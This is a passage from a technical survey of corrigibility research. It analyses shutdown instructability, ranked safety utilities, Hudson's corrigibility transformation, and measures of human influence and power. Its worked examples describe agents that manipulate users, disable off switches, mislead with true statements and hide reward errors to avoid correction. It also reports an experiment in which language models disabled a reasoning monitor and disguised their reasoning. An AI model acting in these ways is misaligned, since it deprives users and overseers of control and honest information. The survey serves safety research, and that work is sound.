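so the penalty counts from its first decision onwards. Since H is the human's own request, which has to travel along the wire, a large enough k makes the agent repair worn wiring as well as avoid disobedient subagents. It also has to obey in circumstances where the human never actually asks, because an intervention does not need to have positive probability.

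### The bridging assumption

Whether these agents are shutdown instructable depends mostly on the assumption about vigilance. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption because it links the designs, which provide indifference to the request, with the definition, which requires a human who asks for shutdown whenever she needs to.

Neither design ensures that this assumption holds. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to change what the human asks for by interfering with her judgement, but the agent may still interfere for other reasons. She may also need help that the agent has no reason to give. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, list the need for a vigilant human who always inspects the agent's first decision as a limitation of indifference.

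The bridging assumption is most plausible where influencing the human takes a lot of resources and has no other use, and where she can judge the agent's plans without its help. Designers also have the least to worry about in these cases.

### Manipulation that pays for another reason

Another chatbot example can illustrate Carey and Everitt's counterexample for both kinds of indifference. Half of the users enjoy the conversation (l = 1) and half do not (l = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate its user (m = 1) or not (m = 0). Without manipulation, users ask it to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation. Manipulation persuades half of the users who dislike the conversation not to ask. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who enjoys it and −3 to one who does not, and shutdown is worth 0.

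The chatbot's own utilities are U_N = γm + s and U_S = −βs, where γ and β are positive and s is 1 if the conversation continues. It therefore gets a bonus of γ for manipulating the user (m = 1), whatever the user then asks for. This bonus could arise, for instance, if its training rewarded flattery.

- If the chatbot is utility indifferent, it makes its first decision to maximise E[U_N | H=1], which is γ + 1 with manipulation and 1 without. It manipulates. If the user asks it to stop, U_S is highest at s = 0, so it obeys.
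- If it is causally indifferent, its score with an obedient second decision is also γ + 1 with manipulation and 1 without, because U_S adds nothing when the chatbot shuts down. It behaves in the same way.

| User | Share | Utility with an honest, obedient chatbot | Utility with an indifferent chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the conversation | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dislikes it and asks to stop despite manipulation | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
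| Dislikes it and is talked out of asking | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The indifferent chatbot is obedient and cautious, but its user is vigilant with a probability of only ¾. All the other assumptions in the first table hold, so the failure is due to the bridging assumption alone. The size of the bonus makes no difference, because a chatbot that gains even 0.001 by manipulating its users will do so, although this lowers their average utility by ¾.

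(These formulas correct the published figure, which has H = l ∧ (d1 ∨ ε) and U = s(3l − 4), with d1 for manipulation and ε for a coin toss. Taken literally, they would make manipulation bring the request into line with the user's values, contrary to the accompanying text, and the average would be −½. Exchanging the two logical operators, and the numbers 3 and 4, restores the behaviour that the text describes and the −¼ that Carey and Everitt report. The worst outcome is then −3, where the text has −4.)

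The chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on the request, so checking for one does not reveal the problem. Carey's thesis uses a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence something either as a means to higher utility or as a side effect. Here the chatbot changes the request as a side effect of earning γ.

### When a value learner is shutdown aligned

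A CIRL agent maximises the human's utility. In the last example it would not manipulate anyone, because honesty is worth ½ to the user and manipulation −¼. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned under four assumptions:

1. By its second decision, the agent's observations tell it the human's values.
2. Its decision settles whether the system shuts down.
3. The human does not request shutdown when continuing would be better.
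4. The agent knows everything that the human has observed, apart from her values.

The idea is that an agent in this position can compare continuing with shutdown at least as well as the human can. It wants what is best for her and controls shutdown, so it never continues when stopping would be better. This argument doesn't seem to need the third assumption. The published proof uses that assumption because it starts from the request that a vigilant human would have made.

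Carey and Everitt suggest that CIRL could lead from alignment to instructability, since they also proved that an aligned agent must follow the requests it receives if it is uncertain whether shutdown is better. However, the two results are hard to combine. An agent that knows the human's values and everything she has observed also knows whether shutdown is better given her information. If it must still consider shutdown possibly better after every observation, then shutdown has to be better every time. An aligned agent would then always shut down, which the theorem about following requests excludes. The only exception is the trivial case in which the human never asks for shutdown and never needs to.

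### A wrong model of the human

The proof also assumes that the agent correctly models how people respond to it. Carey's earlier objection to CIRL was about programmers making a mistake in the reward function. In Carey and Everitt's example, the agent has the right utility function but may be wrong about how manipulation affects the human's instructions.

The human wants shutdown (0), task 1 or task 2, each with probability ⅓, and gives an instruction of 0, 1 or 2. If the agent does not manipulate her, she says what she wants. If it does, her instruction shifts by one or two places, depending on which kind of person she is. With a shift of one, she says 1 when she wants 0, 2 when she wants 1, and 0 when she wants 2. Doing the task she wants is worth 1 to her, running in any other case is worth −1, and shutdown is worth 0. Manipulation also adds a small benefit b whenever the system runs.

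If the agent is confident that the shift is one place, it can manipulate her, undo the shift, and also collect the benefit. The results below use b = 0.1.

| What she wants | Honest and obedient | Manipulates, right about the shift | Manipulates, wrong about the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Shuts down: 0 | Shuts down: 0 | Does task 1: −0.9 |
| Task 1 | Does task 1: 1 | Does task 1: 1.1 | Does task 2: −0.9 |
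| Task 2 | Does task 2: 1 | Does task 2: 1.1 | Shuts down: 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.73 | −0.6 |

The manipulative policy is worth ⅔(1 + b) if the agent is right about the shift and −⅔(1 − b) if it is wrong. The honest, obedient policy is worth ⅔ with either kind of person, because it doesn't depend on the shift. With b = 0.1, the agent manipulates if it is more than 95% confident about the shift, risking a loss of about 1.27 for a gain of about 0.07. That is a reasonable bet if its confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the human has no way to correct the agent.

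Carey and Everitt report more than ⅔ for a correct model and −⅔ for a wrong one, which is close to these results when b is small. But their figure sets b = 1, which gives 4/3 and 0 for the same two cases. With a benefit that large, running is never worse for her than shutdown, so the example no longer shows harm.

They also describe the change from one kind of person to the other as preserving vigilance, but it does not when b is small, because a person whose instructions shift by two places says 2 when she wants shutdown. A different change does show that the agent is obstructive. If the person it was right about starts asking for shutdown every time, she is vigilant by definition. The agent interprets every request as a wish for task 2, and with b = 0.1 her average falls to (−0.9 − 0.9 + 1.1)/3 ≈ −0.23.

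*The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values as a reason a CIRL agent can stay incorrigible.

### Writing the definition in as constraints

Carey and Everitt's algorithm, constrained optimisation, takes any utility function R and returns the policy with the highest E^π[R] among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any policy meets these constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. A version that replaces them with the condition for shutdown alignment guarantees only shutdown alignment.

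In the indifferent chatbot example, the constraints rule out the policy "manipulate, then obey". Let R be the chatbot's ordinary utility, γm + s. Being honest and obedient then scores ½, because half of the users let the chatbot continue. Manipulating everyone and always shutting down scores γ. That policy meets all three constraints, since users don't need to request a shutdown that will happen anyway. The algorithm therefore returns the honest chatbot if γ is below ½ and the useless one that always shuts down if γ is above ½.

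The algorithm is sound, but it is little help in building the agent. Two of its constraints contain the human's true utility function, and the designers would also need to predict what she will know and ask for under every possible policy to check vigilance. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm with these inputs is not a satisfactory solution, but they argue that instructability could still be useful to designers who had the true function, because the human would keep control if her values changed.

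The algorithm does provide a target for approximate methods. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan, training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, using indifference to remove incentives to lie, and detecting lies with interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings. For caution, they suggest penalising large or irreversible effects, which does not require knowing the human's exact values. They expect some of these methods to fall short of the definition, because it requires vigilance with probability one.

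The proof that instructable policies are beneficial also bounds the harm from occasional lapses in vigilance. Suppose an agent is obedient and cautious, the human fails to be vigilant with probability δ, and continuing is worse than shutdown by at most M. When she is vigilant, she does at least as well as under forced shutdown, so E[U] ≥ −δM. For the indifferent chatbot, δ is ¼ and M is 3, so the bound is −¾, and the actual expected utility is −¼. A small δ is therefore enough for near-safety if M is modest, but not if the agent could cause a catastrophe.

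### Proposals since 2023

Few later papers have checked their own designs against the three conditions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* reports that its definition of not resisting shutdown satisfies neither obedience nor vigilance. The definition can satisfy caution if only states in which the agent has shut down harmlessly count as safe. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the three conditions as additional desirable properties, but states its results in terms of the five requirements from 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates the conditions, but its main theorem concerns a separate set of ranked utilities.

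Thornley's neutral agent compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. In the chatbot example, if the user stops the conversation early, the chatbot gets γ with manipulation and 0 without. If she lets the conversation continue, the chatbot gets γ + 1 with manipulation and 1 without. Manipulation is better in both cases for any positive γ, so the neutral chatbot manipulates. If it then obeys the requests it receives, its users also average −¼.

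## Goals constructed to be corrigible

Carey and Everitt tested designs that are older than their definition. Two recent papers instead define corrigibility first and then construct a goal to satisfy the definition. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks four safety rewards above the task. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* converts almost any existing goal into one that accepts changes.

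### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi numbers the five requirements from 2015 as S1 to S5. A single-round model covers all of them except S4, which concerns successors and needs a model with several rounds.

The single-round model is the partially observable off-switch game with messages added. The assistant sends a message and then acts at once, waits for approval, or switches itself off. The task utility is u_a if the action goes ahead and u_o if it does not, and neither is ever larger than B in size. The assistant has five utilities:

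- Deference: U₁ = 1 if it waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- Access to the switch: U₂ = −|E∅[w] − E′[w]|, where w is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if not. E′ is the expectation after the assistant's move, and E∅ is the expectation if it had done nothing.
- Truthfulness: U₃ = 1 if every statement in its message is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E∅[u_i] − E′[u_i]|, for k auxiliary measures u_i, such as whether the power supply still works.
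- Task reward: U₅ = u_a or u_o.

The assistant maximises the weighted sum U_A = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive and decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. If B = 1 and c = ½, for example, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions.

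### Why the assistant waits

Nayebi's first theorem states that an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero. Within those limits, the agent maximises the task reward.

The main step compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. An assistant that waits gets U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. At worst it also lies, has the greatest possible impact and does the task as badly as possible, which gives α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅. An assistant that doesn't wait gets at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. With the weights above, these values are 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 and −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is better. Similar comparisons show that replacing a lie with a true statement, or a high-impact message with a harmless one, raises U_A.

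This argument holds regardless of what the human knows or how often she makes mistakes. The assistant therefore defers even where Garber and colleagues found that deference is not the best policy, as in their file-deletion example.

The proof assumes that waiting never affects the switch, but the human might approve an action that damages it. A larger α₁ would still make the assistant wait, but U₂ would no longer be guaranteed to stay at 0. The proof also assumes that some true message always keeps the impact at zero. If the approved action changes an auxiliary measure, the assistant may do better by choosing true statements that lead the human to turn it off, which would violate S3, the ban on causing shutdown.

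Because of the absolute value, U₂ also falls when the assistant makes the switch more reliable. Suppose the switch works with probability 0.9 because of worn wiring, and the assistant could raise this to 1 by repairing it. The repair changes the probability by 0.1, so U₂ falls to −0.1. This gives the assistant a reason to leave the wiring alone, whereas a compensated agent just has no reason to repair it.

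### The no-go result and the weighted sum

Nayebi justifies using several utilities with a no-go result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It concerns environments with three features:

- Switching off earns 0 from then on.
- A "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states that humans consider catastrophic have positive rewards.

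An agent that expects a positive reward from continuing will not choose to switch off. It will alter its reward as soon as it can, and it will pass through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a large reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions across these environments.

However, U_A is also a single number. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* answers that the weight gaps avoid the no-go result because they make the first four utilities dominate the task reward. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if U_A were the reward in an environment with a rewire action, the constant would by definition be more than twice the highest possible U_A, and the agent would still rewire.

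The assistant has no reason to rewire its reward because the setup assumes that nothing can replace that reward. The off-switch game has no rewire action, and the assistant always evaluates outcomes with the original formula. An agent with one ordinary reward function would also have no reason to rewire if it judged the consequences by that function rather than by the rewards it would later receive. The weight gaps instead prevent a large task reward from outweighing the safety terms.

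### True statements that mislead

Literal truthfulness does not stop the assistant from choosing which facts to mention. Suppose it proposes to install a program that is free for a month and then costs $30 a month. The user approves with probability 0.9 if she hears only about the free month and with probability 0.2 if she hears both facts. If the task reward favours installation, the assistant mentions only the free month. U₃ is 1 whether it mentions one fact, both or neither, since even an empty message counts as truthful.

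Nayebi acknowledges the problem and relies on U₄ to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. But U₄ measures changes in the world, not what the user understands. If none of the auxiliary measures covers her money, U₄ does not penalize the misleading message. If one does, the assistant has a reason to avoid the installation even when she wants it and knows the price.

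One measure added in the workshop version could even encourage concealment. It equals 1 as long as the assistant's utilities and weights stay the same, and it is meant to stop the assistant from changing them or getting people to change them. Suppose the task reward contains an error that people would correct if the assistant pointed it out. Pointing it out would change the measure, so the assistant has a reason to stay silent.

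### Corrigibility without benefit

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent by giving an example in each direction. The first can be illustrated with a failing server. The proposed repair would be worse (u_a = −2) than leaving the server alone (u_o = −1). The assistant truthfully describes the repair and waits, but the human approves everything, so she ends up with −2. In the second example, the repair is worth 0.5 and leaving the server alone is worth 0. The assistant bypasses the off switch and makes the repair without saying anything. The human gains 0.5, but the assistant has violated the conditions on shutdown.

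Corrigibility combined with vigilance and caution, the other two parts of shutdown instructability, does ensure benefit, since Carey and Everitt's theorem then guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. Neither addition is enough alone. In the first example, a vigilant human would stop the repair, but the server would still be failing and she would get −1. Caution alone would not stop a careless human from approving a repair worth −2.

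Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt's approach for assuming access to the human's utility function. This result assumes it too, because vigilance compares u_a with u_o, and the guarantee is useful only if U₅ is what the human really values. Building the assistant doesn't require that function, but checking the benefit does.

### Learned utilities and several rounds

A real assistant would have to learn these utilities from data. Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact by

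(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

The three Δ terms are the margins by which waiting, truth and low impact win in the earlier comparisons. With the weights above, they are 1, 5 and ½. The planning error ε_ctrl is how far the policy falls short of the best possible U_A, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned U_A. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16.

The abstract of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem makes the much stronger assumption that the error is bounded on every possible history. A utility that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in rare situations, and shutdown requests may be among them.

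For several rounds, Nayebi defines a corrigible policy by four conditions:

- C1: If either side chooses shutdown, the assistant shuts down and stays off.
- C2: The assistant does not disable, hide or press the off switch. Its moves also do not raise the expected loss of control, on a scale from 0 to 1, above what doing nothing would lead to.
- C3: Every agent it creates satisfies C1 to C3.
- C4: Within these limits, it maximises the task reward.

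C2 covers gradual loss of control, which a single-round model cannot represent, but the accompanying guarantee is weak. Over ten rounds, it allows a probability of up to about 96% that the loss of control exceeds 0.9 at some point.

The theorem for several rounds also needs large margins, so that no later gain can outweigh a violation now. Each margin must exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄, which makes B_max more than 4α₄, while the margin Δ₃ is less than α₄. Nayebi's calculated limit of 1/3, for the most favourable case, is therefore too high. With γ below 1/9, the assistant gives a reward two rounds away at most little more than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is higher, but does not show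 that this would preserve the margins.

The guarantee of benefit is even more restricted. Its leading term is g − B multiplied by the total discounted weight of the rounds, where g is the lowest expected task utility after any history without a violation and B is the upper limit on task utility. Nayebi notes that the bound is informative only if g ≥ B. Since g cannot exceed B, the two must be equal, so every history without a violation must yield the maximum in every round. The leading term is then 0, and any error makes the bound negative.

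The difficulty arises because the proof allows immediate shutdown to be worth as much as B. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the chatbot example, g can replace g − B. The bound is then informative whenever g is positive and violations are rare enough.

### Checking an arbitrary agent

An attacker might replace the assistant's utilities. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. For any computer program, the proof builds an agent that runs the program, does nothing else while it runs, and violates the conditions if it halts. A program that could check every agent could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any forbidden behaviour, but it does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe.

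Checking a fixed number of steps is easier, because a tester can run the agent. Nayebi claims that a randomised test can in this case decide efficiently whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. The test runs the agent many times, adds noise for privacy, and passes the agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below ¼. This works if the agent and environment are deterministic, but an agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would nearly always pass. Without noise, about 300 runs would reveal a violation by this agent with 95% probability, but no finite number of runs can rule out every smaller probability of a violation.

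Nayebi originally called the framework "implementable" and proposed ways to estimate each utility in current language models, such as using the probability of a stop token for deference. The workshop version describes the results as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a ready-made solution.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson defines corrigibility as a property of a goal, which consists of a reward function R and a discount factor γ. An update is a change to this goal, and shutdown counts as one. A goal is corrigible if the same actions would always be optimal whether or not the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through designated channels. An ordinary goal fails this test because an agent might disable its shutdown button to protect the goal, but would not do so if the goal were guaranteed to survive.

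The transformation has four steps:

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse updates at no cost. Every action a now comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them.
2. For each action, predict Q(s, a₀), the total discounted reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action in state s, refuses updates and continues to pursue that goal.
3. Set the new discount factor to 0 and the new reward to Q(s, a₀), plus a bonus δ > 0 if the agent accepts updates.
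4. Pay this reward when the agent selects the action, before the action takes effect.

Suppose a task is worth 10, people will request shutdown with probability 0.2, and disabling the button costs 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept updates | 8 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the button, refuse updates | 9.5 | 9.5 |
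| Disable the button, accept updates | 9.5 | 9.5 + δ |

If the agent could not refuse updates, its original goal would lead it to disable the button, because disabling it yields 9.5 and leaving it alone yields 8. Once the agent can refuse without losing anything, disabling the button would only reduce its utility. The transformed goal then gives the agent the utility it would have had by refusing, plus a bonus for accepting, so its best action is to leave the button alone and accept updates. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

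The transformed goal is myopic, since each decision depends only on the reward for that decision. The agent can still carry out long plans, because the predictions in Q extend beyond the current decision. These predictions also avoid the fault that led compensated agents to rig the button. A device that presses the button whenever the task fails does not raise Q, because Q is calculated as if the agent will refuse the resulting request.

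Without the bonus, accepting and refusing an update would be equally good, and guaranteeing the goal's survival would not change that. The goal would still meet the definition of corrigibility, even though the agent might refuse every update.

### What the transformation preserves

Hudson's main theorem applies to goals whose reward does not directly depend on which goal the agent has. It states that the transformed goal is corrigible and yields the same expected reward as the original until the first update request. The transformed goal is corrigible because its reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so later changes to the goal cannot affect it. The claim of equal reward assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that the goal stays in place. The same actions are then best under both goals, except for the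 choice to accept updates. Hudson also shows that no corrigible goal does better by the standard of the original goal, if that goal is certain to persist.

Hudson claims that earlier work offered no way to construct corrigible versions of many goals, and only versions with serious drawbacks for others. This is hard to reconcile with the safety layer Holtman had already described, which relies on restrictive assumptions. Hudson objects that a related design by Holtman works only if the agent is not part of the world it models, but in Holtman's 2019 design the agent's reward function is part of that world.

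Because the transformed agent otherwise pursues the original goal, it has some familiar faults. It will not give up any of the task's value to repair worn wiring. It may also block the button when doing so loses no value, so Hudson advises attaching at least a small penalty to interference with the update channel. The chatbot that gets a bonus for manipulating its users will keep manipulating them. Hudson relies on the choice of the original goal to make the agent vigilant and cautious.

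To cover successors, Hudson first subtracts a large penalty for actions that create incorrigible agents, then applies the transformation. Unlike the compensating term of Soares and colleagues, the transformation does not cancel this penalty. But the designers must know which actions to penalise, and Hudson gives no general definition of creating an agent.

### Experiments with the transformation

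Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds and with language models. In the first gridworld, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile shuts it down with probability 0.9. Each tile has a button that disables it, but only one tile is a designated channel for shutdown. The agent should disable only the other tile. Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, small and large rewards for shutting down, and training without the ability to refuse, using 64 runs of each.

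When both tiles were active at the start, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests, close to the maximum of 90%. None of the other groups exceeded 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of tests. The comparison with agents given a large reward for shutting down is less convincing. They could earn 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal, yet they accepted shutdown in 9% of tests. All the agents had first trained on examples that mostly refused shutdown, so this group had probably not trained for long enough to learn that shutting down earned more.

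In the second gridworld, the agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes the agent collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was scarcest, agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95% of tests, compared with 74% for agents given the large reward and 5% for agents trained ordinarily. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit.

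The third experiment gave three language models 64 programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. Another model monitored their reasoning and would stop the code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. Hudson used three different prompts to tell the models to cheat. The figures are averages across the models.

| Prompt | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
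|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests without getting caught | Not possible | 16.2% |
| The same, with a command to disable the monitor | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed goal, with the same command | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often under all three prompts, so the transformed goal did not make them give up the task. Nearly all the disguised reasoning came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, which attempted it in 42% of cases under the first prompt.

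This experiment is weak evidence for the theory because the third prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model could leave the monitor enabled because of that instruction, whatever incentives the transformed goal creates. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to work more reliably than a prompt, but has tested such training only in the gridworlds.

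### What the two definitions demand

Nayebi's conditions apply to a policy's behavior in a shutdown game, while Hudson's apply to the incentives a goal creates when people try to change it, so the constructed agents also differ.

| | Nayebi's assistant | Hudson's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Waits for approval of every action | Acts without approval but accepts updates |
| Honesty | Makes no false statements | May lie if this serves the original goal |
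| Side effects | Puts low impact above the task | Follows the original goal |
| Changes to its goal | May have a reason to avoid causing them | Accepts them through designated channels |

Neither definition implies the other. An agent with a transformed goal can cut power to its button's circuit to speed up the task, which violates C2. The assistant that conceals an error in its task reward can satisfy C1 to C4 without having a corrigible goal in Hudson's sense. If its utilities were certain to survive any correction, it would have no reason to conceal the error, so its optimal action could change.

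The two approaches also require different things of people. With Nayebi's assistant, somebody has to judge each proposal, and an assistant that waits in silence gives that person little information to judge it by. Hudson's agent relies on somebody noticing a problem and sending an update in time, with no guarantee that the agent will help them notice it.

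## Corrigibility as a measure of human influence

Most of the definitions so far, including Nayebi's and Hudson's, either hold for an agent or don't. A chatbot that ignores one stop request in a million fails shutdown instructability, and so does one that ignores half of them. A measure of how much influence the human has can rank these two chatbots. Developers could also train an agent to increase such a measure, or use it to monitor a system already in use. But an agent trained to maximise a formula may exploit any difference between the formula and what its designers meant.

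### Influence over the agent's policy

Alex Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, also devised a measure of how far a human can change an AI's policy. In his model, what the human and the AI do can alter the policies they follow later, for example when the human enters a new policy at a terminal. The measure is

max I(π^H_t ; π^AI_n),

where π^H_t is the human's policy now, π^AI_n is the AI's policy at a later time n, and I is mutual information. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on the policies that the human is able to think of. The calculation takes the current situation and the AI's current policy as given.

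Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X. Suppose the human has two policies, "make the AI paint the walls red" and "make the AI paint them blue", each with probability 1/2. If the AI always adopts the policy she chooses, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its later policy before we know hers and 0 bits after, so the mutual information is 1 bit. An AI that paints the walls blue whatever she does scores 0. If the AI adopts the wrong policy 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the score is 0.53. With one error in a million, the score is about 0.99998.

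An AI that always becomes the opposite of what the human wants also scores 1 bit, because her policy still determines its policy exactly. The chatbot example has the same problem if we treat the user's values as her policy and the chatbot's decision to continue or close as its later policy. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then obeys and the honest, obedient one both score 1 bit, although their expected utilities are −1/2 and 1/2 respectively. The chatbots that always continue or always close score 0.

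Turner pointed out this problem and other cases in which the score is misleading. The score stays high if the AI kills the human just before adopting the policy she asked for. It also rises if she can change the AI in many ways that affect none of its important decisions. Some kinds of manipulation do lower the score, such as steering every human policy towards the same new AI policy. Turner concluded that the measure captures part of the idea of corrigibility but is not safe for a capable AI to optimise.

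Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that similar problems affect measures of influence over the world. One such measure is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry into future states. In one of their examples, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a human who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act:

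- The first interface gives her seven switches that have no effect on her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, worth 9 bits.
- The second lets her reach any of the four goals. She can reach one of them at one of three steps or never do so, which makes 13 possible sequences, worth about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the useless switches.

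A second measure, the mutual information between the human's goal and the outcome, would favour the second interface, but it has the same fault as Turner's. In an example with two goals, an interface that delivers the right goal 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal, scores 0.9 bits. If somebody rewires it so that each goal produces the other, it still scores 0.9 bits, although the human now never gets what she wants. No amount of mutual information guarantees that she can attain any of her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction. If a person can reliably attain each of her possible goals, the mutual information must be at least a certain amount. In the 90% example, this minimum is 0.53 bits.

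### Harms's measure of power

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a measure that takes the human's values into account. It compares how good outcomes are, by a given set of values, when the human's action comes from those values and when it comes from random ones:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Here x stands for the circumstances, including the AI's policy. The other symbols stand for random draws:

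- v and v′ are two independent draws from Q, a fixed distribution over possible values that gives simpler values more weight. Both terms judge the outcome by v, but in both of them the human actually holds v′.
- a is the action that somebody with values v would take.
- d is the outcome when a human who holds v′ takes action a.
- a′ is the action that somebody with values v′ would take.
- d′ is the outcome when a human who holds v′ takes action a′.

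In the first term, the action counts as a mistake because it expresses values the human does not hold. If the outcome is still good by those values, it depends on what she does, not only on what the AI has learned about her.

Harms's example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, so the expected value of her meal is 44.5. If her orders came from random values, the expected value would be 13.3, the average of the three foods. Her power is the difference, about 31. Servants who always bring what she orders raise it to about 57. Servants who read her body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders, reduce it to 0. Her power is also 0 if an AI makes everybody order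 pizza regardless of their values.

Because Q is fixed, an agent that maximises this measure would keep listening to the human however much it learned about her. Even if it were nearly certain that she wanted it to shut down, it would wait for her instruction, because it must also be ready to follow the instructions she would give if she had other values. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference in off-switch games. The measure works less well over longer periods. Shutting down deprives the human's future self of an obedient agent, so an agent that gives every moment equal weight may refuse to do it. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present.

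### Comparison with a null policy

Power alone does not protect the human's values. An AI could reshape them completely if this gave her actions more effect, and the score would rise. Harms therefore compared the AI's policy π with a null policy π₀, under which it does nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power | π] − E[power | π₀]

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the distribution of the values the human is actually likely to hold under π. The function sim is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

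Because the two factors are multiplied, a policy that brainwashes her can still outscore one that leaves her values alone if its empowerment is high enough. A policy with an empowerment of 0.5 that leaves her values alone scores 0.5. A policy that changes her values until the similarity is 0.6 scores 0.42 if its empowerment is 0.7, but 0.54 if its empowerment is 0.9.

The similarity term also penalises harmless influence. Harms acknowledged that it discourages an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, since the discussion might change somebody's mind. A commenter added that it would stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, because the protection would make their values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This comparison with an inactive AI can also go wrong over long periods, as can other counterfactuals about a default policy.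 If the AI did nothing, its developers would probably replace it, and the replacement might change people's values. The real AI would then have a reason to produce the same change. Harms partly addressed this by imagining the AI freezing for only a moment, but he did not claim to have a good definition of manipulation.

### The flaw in the subtracted term

In 2025, Harms described a more serious problem with the formula. It subtracts how good the outcomes are when the action and the human's values match, so an agent can raise its score by making those outcomes terrible.

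Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values, and the human's action always reveals which set it comes from. Outcome A is worth 1 under the first set and 0 under the second, and outcome B is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. A third outcome is worth −10 under both.

An obedient agent produces the outcome that the action specifies. The first term is 1, because the action comes from v. In the second term, the action comes from v′, which agrees with v half the time, so the average is 0.5. The agent's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

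Now suppose the agent can detect the human's values. It produces the terrible outcome whenever her action matches them and obeys her otherwise. In the first term, v and v′ agree half the time, so the average is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 1 = −4.5. In the second term, the action always matches the values, so the average is −10. The score is −4.5 + 10 = 5.5, eleven times that of the obedient agent. In practice, people's actions usually come from their values, so this agent would nearly always produce the terrible outcome. If that outcome were worth −L instead of −10, the score would be (L + 1)/2, which rises as the outcome gets worse.

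Deleting the subtracted term removes this incentive, because the score is then E[v(d)], which is 1 for the obedient agent and −4.5 for the other. But the shorter formula no longer measures the effect of the human's actions. An agent that ignores her and produces something worth 2 to everybody would score 2, whereas it scored 0 in the original formula because the two terms cancelled. Harms was particularly concerned about unclear instructions. If most of the values in Q favour an AI that gathers power, an agent that receives an ambiguous instruction may gather power until somebody clarifies what they want.

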